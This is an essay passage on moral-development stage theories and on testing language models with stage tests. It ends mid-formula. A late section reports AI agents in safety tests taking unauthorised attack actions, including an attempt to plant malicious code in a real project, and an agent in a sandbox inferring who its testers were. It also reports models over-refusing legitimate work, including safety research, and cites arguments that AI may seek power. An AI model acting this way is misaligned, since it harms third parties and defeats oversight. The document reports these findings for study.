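They may also prefer the later argument because it sounds sophisticated, which is why Rest put nonsense items in his test. The musical chairs procedure belongs to one tradition in ethics, that of Immanuel Kant and John Rawls. A utilitarian would add up the consequences instead, and someone who thinks marriage creates special duties would deny that Heinz should reason as though he might be anybody. Calling Stage 6 the most adequate assumes that both are wrong. By 1983, after criticism from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Kohlberg had moderated his claim and held that research on stages could support a moral theory or count against it, but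 could not prove it.

Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would apply only to judgements. It would show that Maria's reasons are better than Paul's, but not what either of them will do.

### Gilligan's objection

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, argued in her 1982 book *In a Different Voice* that his scale captures only one kind of moral maturity. Her best-known example is a pair of eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy thought Heinz should look for another way, such as borrowing money or talking to the druggist, because if he went to prison his wife might get sicker with nobody to help her. Amy scored about a stage lower than Jake on Kohlberg's scale.

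Gilligan thought Amy was trying to keep relationships intact and meet everyone's needs, rather than doing Jake's task badly. Gilligan called this approach an ethic of care. Kohlberg had built his stages on interviews with boys, and Gilligan argued that this was why women often seemed to stop at Stage 3.

The evidence on average scores went against her claim. Lawrence Walker reviewed the research in 1984 and found no sex difference in most studies. Where men scored higher, they often had more education or better jobs than the women. On the DIT, women score slightly higher than men.

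Gilligan was closer to the truth about styles of reasoning, but the difference between men and women is small. In 2000, Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined 113 studies and found that women used care reasoning more than men by 0.28 of a standard deviation, and men used justice reasoning more than women by 0.19. With a gap of 0.28, a randomly chosen woman would use more care reasoning than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time.

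But equal averages for men and women don't rule out the rest of Gilligan's objection, that Kohlberg's manual undervalues care. It could undervalue care equally in men's and women's answers. A man whose main moral strength is noticing who needs help might score at Stage 3 all his life. Comparing men's scores with women's can't show whether his is a lesser kind of morality, because that is an ethical question.

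### The growth-to-goodness assumption

The growth-to-goodness assumption is that reaching a later stage makes someone a better person. Zachary Stein criticises it from inside the field in *Myth Busting and Metric Making* (2008). He was then the senior analyst at Dawson's testing company, and he says openly that the approach he recommends is for sale.

Stein argues that a level score is a fact and doesn't by itself imply a value judgment. An IQ of 100 is neither good nor bad until somebody decides, for example, that it is too low for Mensa membership. Similarly, psychologists can establish that one performance is at a higher level than another, but whether it is coherent, appropriate or successful is a separate question. His company could score the complexity of people's reasoning about leadership long before it was prepared to tell them whether the reasoning was good. Learning to judge that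 took years of work with leadership experts.

Zak Stein compares ranking people by stage tests to a myth in Plato's *Republic*, in which citizens have gold, silver, iron or copper in their blood and belong in the role that suits their metal. According to *Interview with Zak Stein*, a blogger's notes on a conversation, he sees a similar mistake in colonial history. Europeans had more effective technology for war than Native Americans and treated this as proof that their civilisation was more advanced in general.

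Stein rejects using developmental stage tests for hiring, firing or promotion. He says the only guide to how someone will do in a job is how they have done in comparable jobs. That is too strong, because structured interviews and ability tests also predict performance at work. But he has good reason to be cautious, because the same person may perform as much as three or four levels lower in an unfamiliar setting than in a familiar one with support.

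Cook-Greuter prefers to call stages "later" instead of "higher". "Later" doesn't imply greater worth, which suits Graves's view that a level is better only where it fits the conditions. The other terms are harder to make neutral. Cook-Greuter's *Making the case for a developmental perspective* describes the stages as increasingly complex and flexible, and calls movement through them "vertical". Most people would like to be more flexible, and "vertical" brings back the idea of height.

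### How people with higher scores behave

Even if the growth-to-goodness assumption is logically wrong, people at later stages could still behave better on average. Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) reviewed the early research on this. In 10 of the 15 delinquency studies he selected, delinquent adolescents reasoned at a lower moral stage than others. He concluded that the research overall seemed to support a link between moral reasoning and action, but with qualifications for each kind of behaviour.

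Later researchers calculated how strong the link between moral reasoning and behavior is. *Association between Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior* (Wu and Liu, 2014) combined 50 studies of 16,738 people. *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior* (Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo, 2015) updated Blasi's collection to 151 studies. *Moral reasoning in adolescent offenders* (Férriz Romeral, Sobral Fernández and Gómez Fraguela, 2018) covered 72 studies of 9,819 young people. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2021) looked at psychopathy in 23 studies of 4,376 people. *Do ethics matter?* looked at whether employees help out beyond their formal duties.

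| What researchers compared with moral reasoning | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical behaviour | 0.24 | Wu and Liu |
| Unethical behaviour | −0.19 | Wu and Liu |
| Altruism, real-life conduct, resisting conformity | Above 0.20 for each | Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo |
| Honesty | Lower than for those three | Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo |
| Officially recorded delinquency | −0.34 | Férriz Romeral and colleagues |
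| Psychopathy | 0.10, with poorer reasoning | Marshall and colleagues |
| Helpfulness at work | 0.26 | *Do ethics matter?* |

These correlations are real, and about as large as a typical effect in social psychology (around 0.21). A correlation of 0.20 means that moral reasoning and behaviour share 4% of their variance.

The figure for delinquency is probably too high. Férriz Romeral and colleagues corrected it for measurement error, so it estimates the correlation with a perfect test, and they also found signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished. The correlation also varied with the type of test. It was −0.37 when young people had to produce their own reasons, as in Kohlberg's interview, and −0.26 when they chose from a list, as on the DIT.

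The research on delinquency also mostly covers the lower stages. Few adolescents reason beyond Stage 4, so a difference between offenders and their classmates can't show that adults at Stage 5 behave better than adults at Stage 4. Wu and Liu found that the link with immoral behaviour was weaker in adults than in children and adolescents.

The weak link with honesty matters because people often cite a high stage as evidence that someone can be trusted. The result for psychopathy is also discouraging. People with strong psychopathic traits can apparently reason about right and wrong almost as well as anyone else, so an inability to follow moral arguments explains little of the harm they do.

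The correlations that Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo report don't establish their conclusion that promoting moral reasoning is a sound way to reduce immorality. A stable home might improve both a child's reasoning and behaviour, in which case teaching the reasoning alone would do little to change the behaviour.

Spiral Dynamics ranks values, which may predict conduct less well than reasoning does. Someone at the Green stage, for example, may sincerely value community but still not help a neighbour move house. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* describes the usual links between values and behaviour as weak to moderate, and adds that even these may be overestimates. Many studies ask people to describe their own behaviour in general terms, so the answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what they have done.

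### Ego level, intelligence and adjustment

Intelligence could explain some of these results. *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) reports that adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability scored higher on the DIT than college freshmen four or five years older. The adolescents seem likelier to have scored higher because they found the test's abstract sentences easy than because they were more morally mature.

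This objection is weaker against Loevinger's test, because ego level is only modestly related to intelligence. *Intelligence and maturity* reports that ego level correlates more strongly, at 0.54, with the number of words people write. Scorers don't count words, though, and a short answer can score well. "Takes planning", as a completion of "Raising a family...", belongs to the later conscientious stage, while the longer "is nice if you can afford children" belongs to the earlier self-protective stage. In a programme for low-income mothers, ego levels rose although the mothers wrote no more than before. Complex thoughts generally take more words, so the correlation doesn't invalidate the test, but comparisons between talkative and terse people need care.

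People at higher ego levels were more tolerant and better at controlling their impulses after researchers controlled for intelligence. Among 245 adolescent psychiatric patients, ego level explained 13% of the variation in delinquency beyond what intelligence and sex explained. In a group of 144 high-risk adolescents, it explained 4% of the variation in disruptive behaviour. These differences are mostly among young people in the lower half of the scale.

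Ego level had no relation to "self-ease", how comfortable people are with themselves, as the theory predicts, because Loevinger's stages were never meant to measure happiness. Pfaffenberger (2013), in *Exploring the Pathways to Postconventional Personality Development*, expects the later stages to bring personal and professional rewards, but her interviews with 22 people at those stages had mixed results. One of them, a 39-year-old lawyer, wrote that she was "often filled with great sadness" and no longer sure what she would stand up for. Several at the earliest of these stages considered their own growth community superior and its views the only correct ones. All 22 had volunteered online and 14 had a master's degree or doctorate, so they may not be typical. Pfaffenberger also relied on their own accounts, which are weak evidence of how they treat other people.

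### The studies of leaders

Consultants who sell stage assessments often cite a study by the consultant David Rooke and the management professor William Torbert. Maureen Metcalf, who writes about leadership, says the study influenced her view that leaders need to reach the Strategist stage. Strategist is a late stage on Torbert's adaptation of Loevinger's scale, and about 10% of managers reach it.

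In *The CEO's Role in Organizational Transformation*, published in The Systems Thinker, Rooke and Torbert describe working with ten organisations for about four years each and testing their chief executives. Five of the executives were at the Strategist stage or later, and five were at earlier stages. All five organisations with late-stage leaders improved, going through 15 "transformations" between them, while the other five went through none.

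The contrast is smaller if we count organisations that prospered. All five with later-stage leaders did, as did two of the five with earlier-stage leaders. If the leader's stage made no difference, the three that didn't prosper would still all fall in the earlier-stage group about 8% of the time (10 of the 120 ways of picking three organisations from ten). The count of transformations, 15 to 0, looks stronger, but it uses Torbert's own stages of organisational development, and several transformations in one company are not independent evidence.

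Rooke and Torbert were evaluating their own consulting work, and they noticed the pattern only in retrospect. They explained the two exceptions afterwards by pointing out that both chief executives had confided in a consultant and colleagues who were Strategists. In the three failures, the chief executive had become distant from such people. Leaders who get on with their consultants may do better, or consultants may think more highly of leaders who listen to them. Ten cases are too few to separate either possibility from the effect of the leader's stage.

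Other studies use ratings from colleagues. *Looking through the lens of leadership* found that executives at higher levels on Kegan's interview got better ratings from superiors, peers and subordinates. *Big Five Personality and Leadership Developmental Levels as Predictors of Leader Performance* (Strang, 2006) found that developmental level predicted performance even after controlling for personality. These designs are better because the people rating the leader don't also assign the stage. But intelligence and experience could still raise both scores, and executives on a training programme are a select group. *The use of constructive-developmental theory to advance the understanding of leadership* (McCauley, Drath and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research based on Kegan, Torbert and Kohlberg and found "mixed support" for the idea that a leader's stage affects how well they lead.

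### What a typical correlation means for two people

Maria has a higher moral reasoning score than Paul. How likely is it that she also behaves better? If scores and behaviour both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of $r$, the probability for a randomly chosen pair is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With $r = 0.20$, this comes to about 0.56, so the higher scorer would behave better in about 56 of 100 such pairs, compared with 50 by chance. Even the correlation of 0.34 for delinquency raises this to only about 61.

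A bigger gap between the scores raises the probability a little. If Maria scored two standard deviations above Paul, roughly the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles, the probability that she behaves better than he does would still be only about 61% at $r = 0.20$. As a group, people in the top tenth by score would behave about 0.35 of a standard deviation better than average. That difference could be noticeable across a large organisation, although it reveals little about any one member.

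A high score on Kohlberg's interview is good evidence that Maria can argue from principle, because the interviewer has just heard her do it. It is weak evidence that she behaves somewhat better than average, and even weaker evidence that she is honest. A score from a Spiral Dynamics questionnaire would not support even these weak conclusions, because none of the correlations come from tests of Graves's levels. Her employer would learn more by finding out how she and Paul handled the last round of redundancies.

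## Giving a language model a test made for people

Anyone can paste the Heinz dilemma into a chatbot and get an answer, but assigning a developmental stage to that answer requires several choices, some of which hardly arise with human subjects.

### Setting up the test

A researcher needs dilemmas that the model will discuss. Tanmay and colleagues left out one of the DIT's six dilemmas, about giving a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers, because most of the models they tested did not respond to it. The researcher must also decide whether to give the model a role. In a 2025 EMNLP study, models answer as teachers, and the study's guidelines assign each response to one of Kohlberg's six stages. The same model might score differently in another role or with none.

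Small changes in layout can also affect the score. When Tanmay and colleagues asked GPT-3 to rank the twelve considerations in a dilemma, it often chose the ones in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content. The researchers therefore presented each dilemma in 48 versions, combining eight orders of the considerations with all six orders of the possible verdicts. This repetition makes the score for one model more precise, but the 48 versions don't count as 48 separate subjects.

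The DIT is scored by a formula. If the model writes its answers freely, another language model usually scores them in practice. Researchers then compare the score with human scores. Average adults have P-scores of about 40 to 46 and graduate students about 53 to 63, so a model that scores 50 can look advanced or mediocre depending on which group the researcher picks.

### The first scores

In 2023, Tanmay and colleagues tested seven models on nine dilemmas, five from the DIT and four that the researchers wrote. Google's PaLM 2 gave no answer to one dilemma, so the table uses the other eight. The P-score is the share of ranking points that go to post-conventional considerations.

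| Model | P-score on eight dilemmas |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.8 |
| ChatGPT, December 2022 | 56.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat (70B) | 52.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 52.2 |
| ChatGPT, July 2023 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | 31.2 |
| Random ranking | 31.3 |

GPT-4 averaged 55.68 across all nine dilemmas, in the range for graduate students, but its scores varied widely. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report that it scored 87 out of a possible 90 on whether a head teacher should stop a student newspaper, and 31 on whether to report an escaped prisoner who has led an exemplary life.

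They also tested three of the models in other languages. GPT-4's score fell to 42.39 in Hindi, about that of an average adult. On the Heinz dilemma alone, it scored 64 in English and 34 in Chinese. ChatGPT scored 25.63 in Hindi, worse than random ranking. Khandelwal and colleagues warned that their results were not a reliable basis for letting models make moral judgements.

Han gave ChatGPT the short behavioural version of the test, and it scored 45.83, at the 40th percentile of his undergraduates. It answered that a woman should report the escaped prisoner, and its reasons were about upholding the law. Han then had it read Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, extract the moral lessons and apply them to the prisoner. ChatGPT changed its answer and gave post-conventional reasons. Han interprets this as moral learning, but on Kohlberg's theory people don't move up a stage by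 reading one letter, and a model that was simply following his instruction would have done the same.

### Thirteen models, six dilemmas

The most detailed study to use Kohlberg's own stages is *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, which Aryan Kasat, Smriti Singh and two colleagues published in March 2026. They tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and the much smaller Ministral 8B. Their six dilemmas were about Heinz, a runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise.

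The researchers gave each model three versions of each dilemma: a plain question, one with an instruction to reason step by step, and one with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected three responses from each model for each version, over 600 in total, and had a language model assign each response to a stage.

| Stage | Language models | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
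| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

86% of the models' answers were post-conventional, compared with about 20% in the human baseline. Every model's average score was between 5.00 and 6.00, and size group explained only about 5% of the variation in scores.

The average rose from 5.20 for the plain question to 5.61 for the moral philosopher prompt. Because this difference was not statistically significant, Kasat and colleagues conclude that post-conventional reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out". That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect, and a gap of 0.41 is large when the best and worst models are only one stage apart.

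The choice of dilemma affected the stage even less, with averages ranging from 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues call this consistency "near-robotic" because people usually reason at different stages about different problems. They argue that a system giving identical outputs to different problems isn't reasoning about them.

But the models' choices varied with the dilemma, so they were evidently responding to something in the stories. They almost always chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, almost never in the doctor dilemma, and were divided over Heinz and the lifeboat. Scores so close to the top of a scale also have little room to vary. And when Kohlberg's boys gave most of their answers at one stage, researchers counted it as evidence that the boys really were at a stage. The same pattern can't count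 against the models without further argument.

### When the reasons and the choice don't match

Kasat and colleagues also compared each model's reasons with the action it chose. Overall, the two were fairly closely associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models regularly gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions the researchers considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. The researchers call this mismatch moral decoupling. It was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two large models trained to reason at length.

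A model that argues for one thing and chooses another has a real fault, whether or not Kohlberg's theory is right. But it is hard to decide which stage an action belongs to. Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their verdicts, while the study plots action against stage as if breaking the rule were the principled choice. If a model says the doctor should tell the truth because patients have a right to decide about their own lives, it is following a rule for a Stage 5 reason and not contradicting itself.

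Some of the reported decoupling may be of this kind. In a cleaner test, the model would commit to a principle, and researchers would then check whether its choice follows from it. Kasat and colleagues suggest a similar test for future work, using dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the action the reasoning supports.

### The moral ventriloquism hypothesis

Kasat and colleagues propose an explanation for their results: the models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without developing as moral reasoners do. They call this moral ventriloquism and attribute it to training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually have people or another AI compare its answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Raters tend to prefer answers about dignity, universal rights and preventing harm, which are also the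 themes of Kohlberg's highest stages. A model could therefore learn to produce such answers whenever it is given a dilemma.

Kasat and colleagues show that the models use post-conventional language, but they treat their explanation for it as a hypothesis, because showing what produces the language would require looking inside the models. They also acknowledge a risk of circularity, since the training and the scoring reward the same kind of answer.

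Their main attempt at a control is Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mostly for programming, which used a sparser moral vocabulary. It scored 5.33 in their table, above GPT-4o at 5.22 and well above Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size, at 5.00, although they say it had a lower average stage. If training on approved moral answers raised the stage, the programming model should have scored lower than Qwen3-32B.

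They also expected genuine moral reasoning to rise through the stages as models get bigger, and to settle around Stage 4, where most adults are. Neither expectation is well founded. A small model is not an earlier stage of a large one, so testing the same model at several points in its training would be a better way to look for development. There is also no reason why a good reasoner should end up at the human average; chess programs, for example, surpassed it.

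### Checking the study's figures

The human baseline is poorly supported. Kasat and colleagues attribute it to the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, and to "the broader moral development literature". The Moral Machine recorded people's choices but not their reasons, so it can't have shown how people are distributed across Kohlberg's stages. The percentages are also very round. But even if the share of adults reasoning at Stages 5 and 6 were double the baseline figure, it would be 40%, less than half the models' 86%.

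A bigger problem is that three language models did the scoring and no human checked them. Their average scores were close, from 5.35 to 5.47, but all three had been through the kind of training that is supposed to cause ventriloquism, so they may all overrate the same phrases. They also put 31% of the answers at Stage 6, which Kohlberg had dropped from his final scoring manual.

The study also measures how far the models are from the human baseline, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap. If $P$ is the models' distribution, $Q$ is the human one, $M$ is the average of the two and $H$ is entropy in bits, then

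$$\text{JSD} = H(M) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2} \approx 2.172 - \frac{1.549+2.085}{2} \approx 0.36$$

using the percentages in the table above. Some software reports the square root instead, which is about 0.60. Kasat and colleagues report an average of 0.71 across models. One of their captions gives a range of 0.20 to 0.76, and another says that every model is above 0.60, which can't both be right.

Averaging 13 separate divergences normally gives a higher figure than pooling all the answers, but with these percentages the average could not exceed about 0.70 bits, even if each model gave all its answers at a single stage. A heat map in the appendix suggests another explanation. It shows hardly any answers below Stage 5, and only two models have any at Stage 4, about 11% each. If the heat map is right, about 98% of the answers were post-conventional rather than 86%. A model with all its answers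 at Stages 5 and 6 would be at least 0.61 bits from the baseline.

The averages disagree too. The table implies a mean stage of 5.12, while the mean of the 13 models' averages is 5.38. The exact size of the gap is therefore unreliable, but the models score far above the baseline in every version of the figures. Developers have since released newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5, and we can't infer their scores from the study.

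### Why the same score could mean something else

A stage test could fail for a language model in the same way that an eye test fails for someone who has memorised the chart. That person can recite the bottom row without seeing it, so correct answers are no longer evidence of good eyesight. Similarly, a model's answers could all deserve their scores without being evidence of its maturity.

Language models' training text includes Kohlberg's theory, the Heinz dilemma and decades of commentary on which answers are the most advanced. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, describe a more general difficulty they call the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate reasoning without understanding it. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, distinguishes performance from competence in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026). Performance means producing morally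 appropriate answers, and competence means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

Recall alone doesn't explain GPT-4's scores. In Khandelwal and colleagues' table, they average 55.6 on the five published dilemmas and 55.8 on the four new ones, which it can't have seen before. (Random ranking would score five points higher on the new ones, so GPT-4 did slightly worse on them relative to chance.) But a model that can recognise a principled argument by how it sounds can do so in an unfamiliar story too. People can also do this. In 1983, Nicholas Emler and colleagues found that right-wing students raised their P-scores when they answered as a left-wing radical would.

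Training on approved answers creates a different problem. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how such training has brought models' moral answers closer to human values but has also taught models to say what their raters want to hear. These two effects are hard to distinguish by human approval. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated a language model's moral explanations as better than other people's, and its advantage was larger for serious wrongs than for breaches of convention. The model's explanations may have been better, but a model trained to win such comparisons would probably win them even if its explanations weren't better.

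Finally, language models have not gone through the earlier stages. In Kohlberg's theory, people reach Stage 5 after years of living by Stage 4 and running into its problems. A person's high score is therefore also a sign that they have spent years acquiring habits as well as arguments. The correlation of about 0.2 between moral reasoning and ethical behaviour was measured in people who had developed this way. A language model learns from text written by people at every stage, in no developmental order, so researchers would have to measure the correlation again for models before relying on it.

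### Whether the history matters

An ability can be real no matter how someone acquired it. An adult who learned French from recordings can speak French, even though they didn't learn it as a child. Similarly, if a model reliably identifies what matters in a moral problem and draws sensible conclusions, it would be odd to deny that it can reason about morality because it never went through a stage of fearing punishment.

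The philosopher Seth Lazar makes the best case for this view in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. He thinks that models pick up a good deal of moral understanding from learning to predict text, much as they pick up other knowledge, and that the best ones probably reason about morality better than the median human. He distinguishes analytical competence (recognising and understanding reasons) from behavioural competence (being disposed to act on them), and his claims are mainly about the first.

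This reply refutes the argument that a model can't have the ability because it has the wrong history. But it doesn't show that the stage score is good evidence of the ability, because a model could get the same score without it. Better evidence would come from tests that are hard to pass by imitation. A competent model should change its answer when a morally relevant fact changes and keep it when an irrelevant one does. In May's example, lying to one's spouse may be fine if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference.

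Unfamiliar dilemmas for such tests are not hard to produce. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) took 16 dilemmas from Kohlberg's interview, the DIT and a related test, and had a language model rewrite each one once for each of nine factors, such as emotions, relationships and the law. This made 144 new scenarios. A researcher could also vary one fact at a time.

### Testing for competence

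*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on evaluating models' moral competence and found that they focus too much on verdicts and too little on the quality of the reasoning. Verdicts can also be unstable. May and his co-authors mention a study in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they answered it as multiple choice or wrote a brief answer.

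Newer work tries to test the separate skills that moral reasoning requires. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' analyses of twelve short cases, using judges who didn't know which were which. The models did at least as well as people who were not experts. But several models did worse than people when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant detail. Stage-test dilemmas such as the Heinz story barely test the ability to pick out relevant facts, because they contain almost no irrelevant detail.

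Lazar's group has since applied the same idea to 1,000 cases with several kinds of distraction. The better models picked out much the same morally relevant features with or without the distractions, but the distractions thoroughly confused a very small model. Lazar thinks models are close to mastering this skill, at least for short written cases, but concedes that the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

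A second result in the models' favour depends on how their answers are marked. Researchers at New York University and Scale AI had philosophers write marking criteria for 1,000 moral cases, and the best models met about 60 to 70% of them. Nobody knew what a human would have scored. When Lazar and a colleague gave models the instructions that the philosophers had received for writing the criteria, the models' scores rose to as much as 89%. At least part of the original shortfall arose because the models and the philosophers had been answering different questions.

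Other results are less favourable. One of Lazar's studies tested whether models would help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, when helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience. Grok helped nearly everyone, including many people it should have refused. Claude and Gemini were better at telling these cases apart, though they too refused more than they should have. On a stage test, many of these models would probably explain very well why people don't always have to obey an unjust law.

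Lazar's group also measured coherence. If a model agrees that saving ten people is better than saving five, it should prefer saving ten to some unrelated benefit at least as often as it prefers saving five to that benefit. The researchers wrote 100 ordered lists of seven statements each and compared every statement with 30 others. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a model without the later phases of training scored 10%. Without human scores on the same lists, it is hard to say how bad 75% is. But a model whose preferences reverse for no reason a quarter of the time doesn't have the single underlying structure that a stage is supposed to be.

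### What models say and what they do

All of this evidence concerns what models say or recommend. Evidence about what they do comes mostly from safety tests, in which a model works as an agent that can run programs and use the internet.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well such agents could carry out cyberattacks, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counts 19 instances across 122 attempts. In the most serious one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

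In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 did this and draws broader lessons about how models behave and how people oversee them.

Whether the agent knew that its targets were real matters when comparing its judgement with its conduct. If it did, and would have called such an attack harmful when asked, the mismatch would be more serious than moral decoupling, where both the reasons and the choice are only text. The institute said while its analysis was still under way that it could not be certain how far the agent had thought it was in a fictional scenario, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. The institute also did not score Mythos 5 on Kohlberg's scale, so the incident can't show whether a high stage score goes with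 better conduct.

Conduct also varies with the situation and the model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research. Kasat and colleagues had given that model an average stage of 5.56, which would not have helped predict either result. Newer models don't always behave better. In simulations that UK AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

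Tests of conduct have a weakness too, because a model may realise it is being tested. In April 2026 the institute described an agent that it had placed in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A model that behaves well because it has worked out who is watching may not behave as well in ordinary work. The problem is at least as bad for stage tests, since a model is unlikely to mistake the Heinz dilemma for a real request.

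## Proposals to train or rank AI systems by stage

If a language model's high score is suspect because the model never went through the earlier stages, one response is to build an AI that does. Ben Goertzel, who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), was planning this years before chatbots could discuss the Heinz dilemma. AGI means AI that can think about as wide a range of things as a person can.

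### Raising an AI like a child

In the mid-2000s Goertzel and his colleague Stephan Bugaj adapted Piaget's theory to software, using four cognitive stages called infantile, concrete, formal and reflexive. They defined each stage by the problems an AI could solve and by how it controlled its own reasoning. A reflexive AI could examine and change the way it thinks, an ability beyond any stage in Piaget's theory.

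At the AGI-08 workshop in 2008, they also presented ethical stages that combined Kohlberg's theory of justice with Gilligan's ethic of care. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) describes the stages as follows:

| Stage | How an AI at this stage would treat others |
|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Shows empathy now and then, but no consistent regard for anyone's rights or feelings |
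| Conventional | Understands fairness and law and order; empathises mostly with those who resemble it |
| Mature | Works its principles into a coherent system, and uses reason to decide when to follow its empathy |
| Enlightened | Gives up moral certainty, feels compassion for all sentient beings and watches itself for relapses |

Goertzel and Pitt infer that teachers should match their lessons to the AI's stage. An AI that hasn't yet learned to share with its peers would learn little from a lesson on the abstract nature of justice. They planned to start with computer game characters taught by human players.

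All the evidence for this comes from humans, since nobody had an AGI to observe. The definition of maturity also kept changing without any new observations. In 2008, a mature AI had to integrate logic and empathy. In *AGI, Ethics, Cognitive Synergy and Ethical Synergy* (2009), Goertzel required it to integrate five kinds of ethics, one for each of five types of memory, and by 2012 there were six kinds.

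Goertzel and Pitt also give a good reason to doubt that a machine would develop in the same order as humans. They trace human empathy to an infant's physical contact with its parents and to people's ability to breathe in time with each other, neither of which an AI would have. They recommend giving it a system of goals unlike ours. A machine with a different body, childhood and set of motives might learn morality in another order, or in no fixed order. Language models have since learned to write about abstract justice without any childhood experience of sharing. Goertzel and Pitt could reply that this is the ungrounded knowledge they warned about, but they would then need a way to distinguish it from grounded knowledge.

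In *Cognitive morality and artificial intelligence (AI)*, Kumar and Choudhury (2023) suggest classifying existing AI systems by Kohlberg's stages. They describe their research as exploratory.

### An AI above the lower colours

Thompson (2023), in *Integrated AI*, uses Spiral Dynamics to describe where AI is taking humanity. Most of the account describes how people at each level see AI. People at Red see a rival or a weapon, people at Blue see a threat to truth or a tool for keeping order, and people at Orange see a way to get what they want. At Coral, the level that Beck and Cowan could not describe, AI becomes "a focal point of infinite bliss".

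Thompson puts AI above the lower levels because it never gets angry and has no drive for domination (Red) or achievement (Orange). He infers that it will inevitably help all of humanity move up the spiral.

Lacking a wish to dominate others is different from having outgrown it. A pocket calculator has no such wish, but it hasn't reached the Yellow stage. An AI could also seek power without feeling anything. At the workshop where Goertzel and Bugaj presented their ethical stages, Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems will probably try to protect themselves and acquire resources, since both are useful for almost any goal.

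Thompson supports using Spiral Dynamics mainly by listing places where people have applied it, including the US Internal Revenue Service, the Federal Aviation Administration and a gold-mining company. These examples show that organisations have used the theory, but not that it is valid. Thompson doesn't report any test that assigned an AI to one of the theory's colour-coded stages, and the last of his charts of humanity's progress is hypothetical.

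### Training a model towards Stage 6

A Japanese project has gone further and trained models. It originally argued, in 2025, that intelligence and morality are separate, so an AI can gain one without the other. Language models learn from text written mostly by people who are rational but put themselves first, and the project warned that a superintelligence with that outlook might deceive anyone who got in its way. It concluded that developers should help AI grow "vertically", to a stage at which it values the harmony of the whole, including humanity. The project estimates that at most 1% of adults have reached that stage.

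Endo's *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment that targeted Kohlberg's Stage 6 in three model families: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

1. GPT-4o wrote 50 moral dilemmas in Japanese, on subjects from environmental justice to the governance of AI. An expert in adult development checked them.
2. The model answered each dilemma in its usual way, then rated its own answer against Kohlberg's six stages. The ratings played no part in the training.
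3. GPT-4o produced a Stage 6 answer to each dilemma, appealing to principles such as justice and human dignity. Experts checked these too.
4. Endo trained the model to reproduce the Stage 6 answers, and then to prefer them to its original ones.

The last step used a standard technique called direct preference optimisation. For a dilemma $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it adjusts the model to reduce

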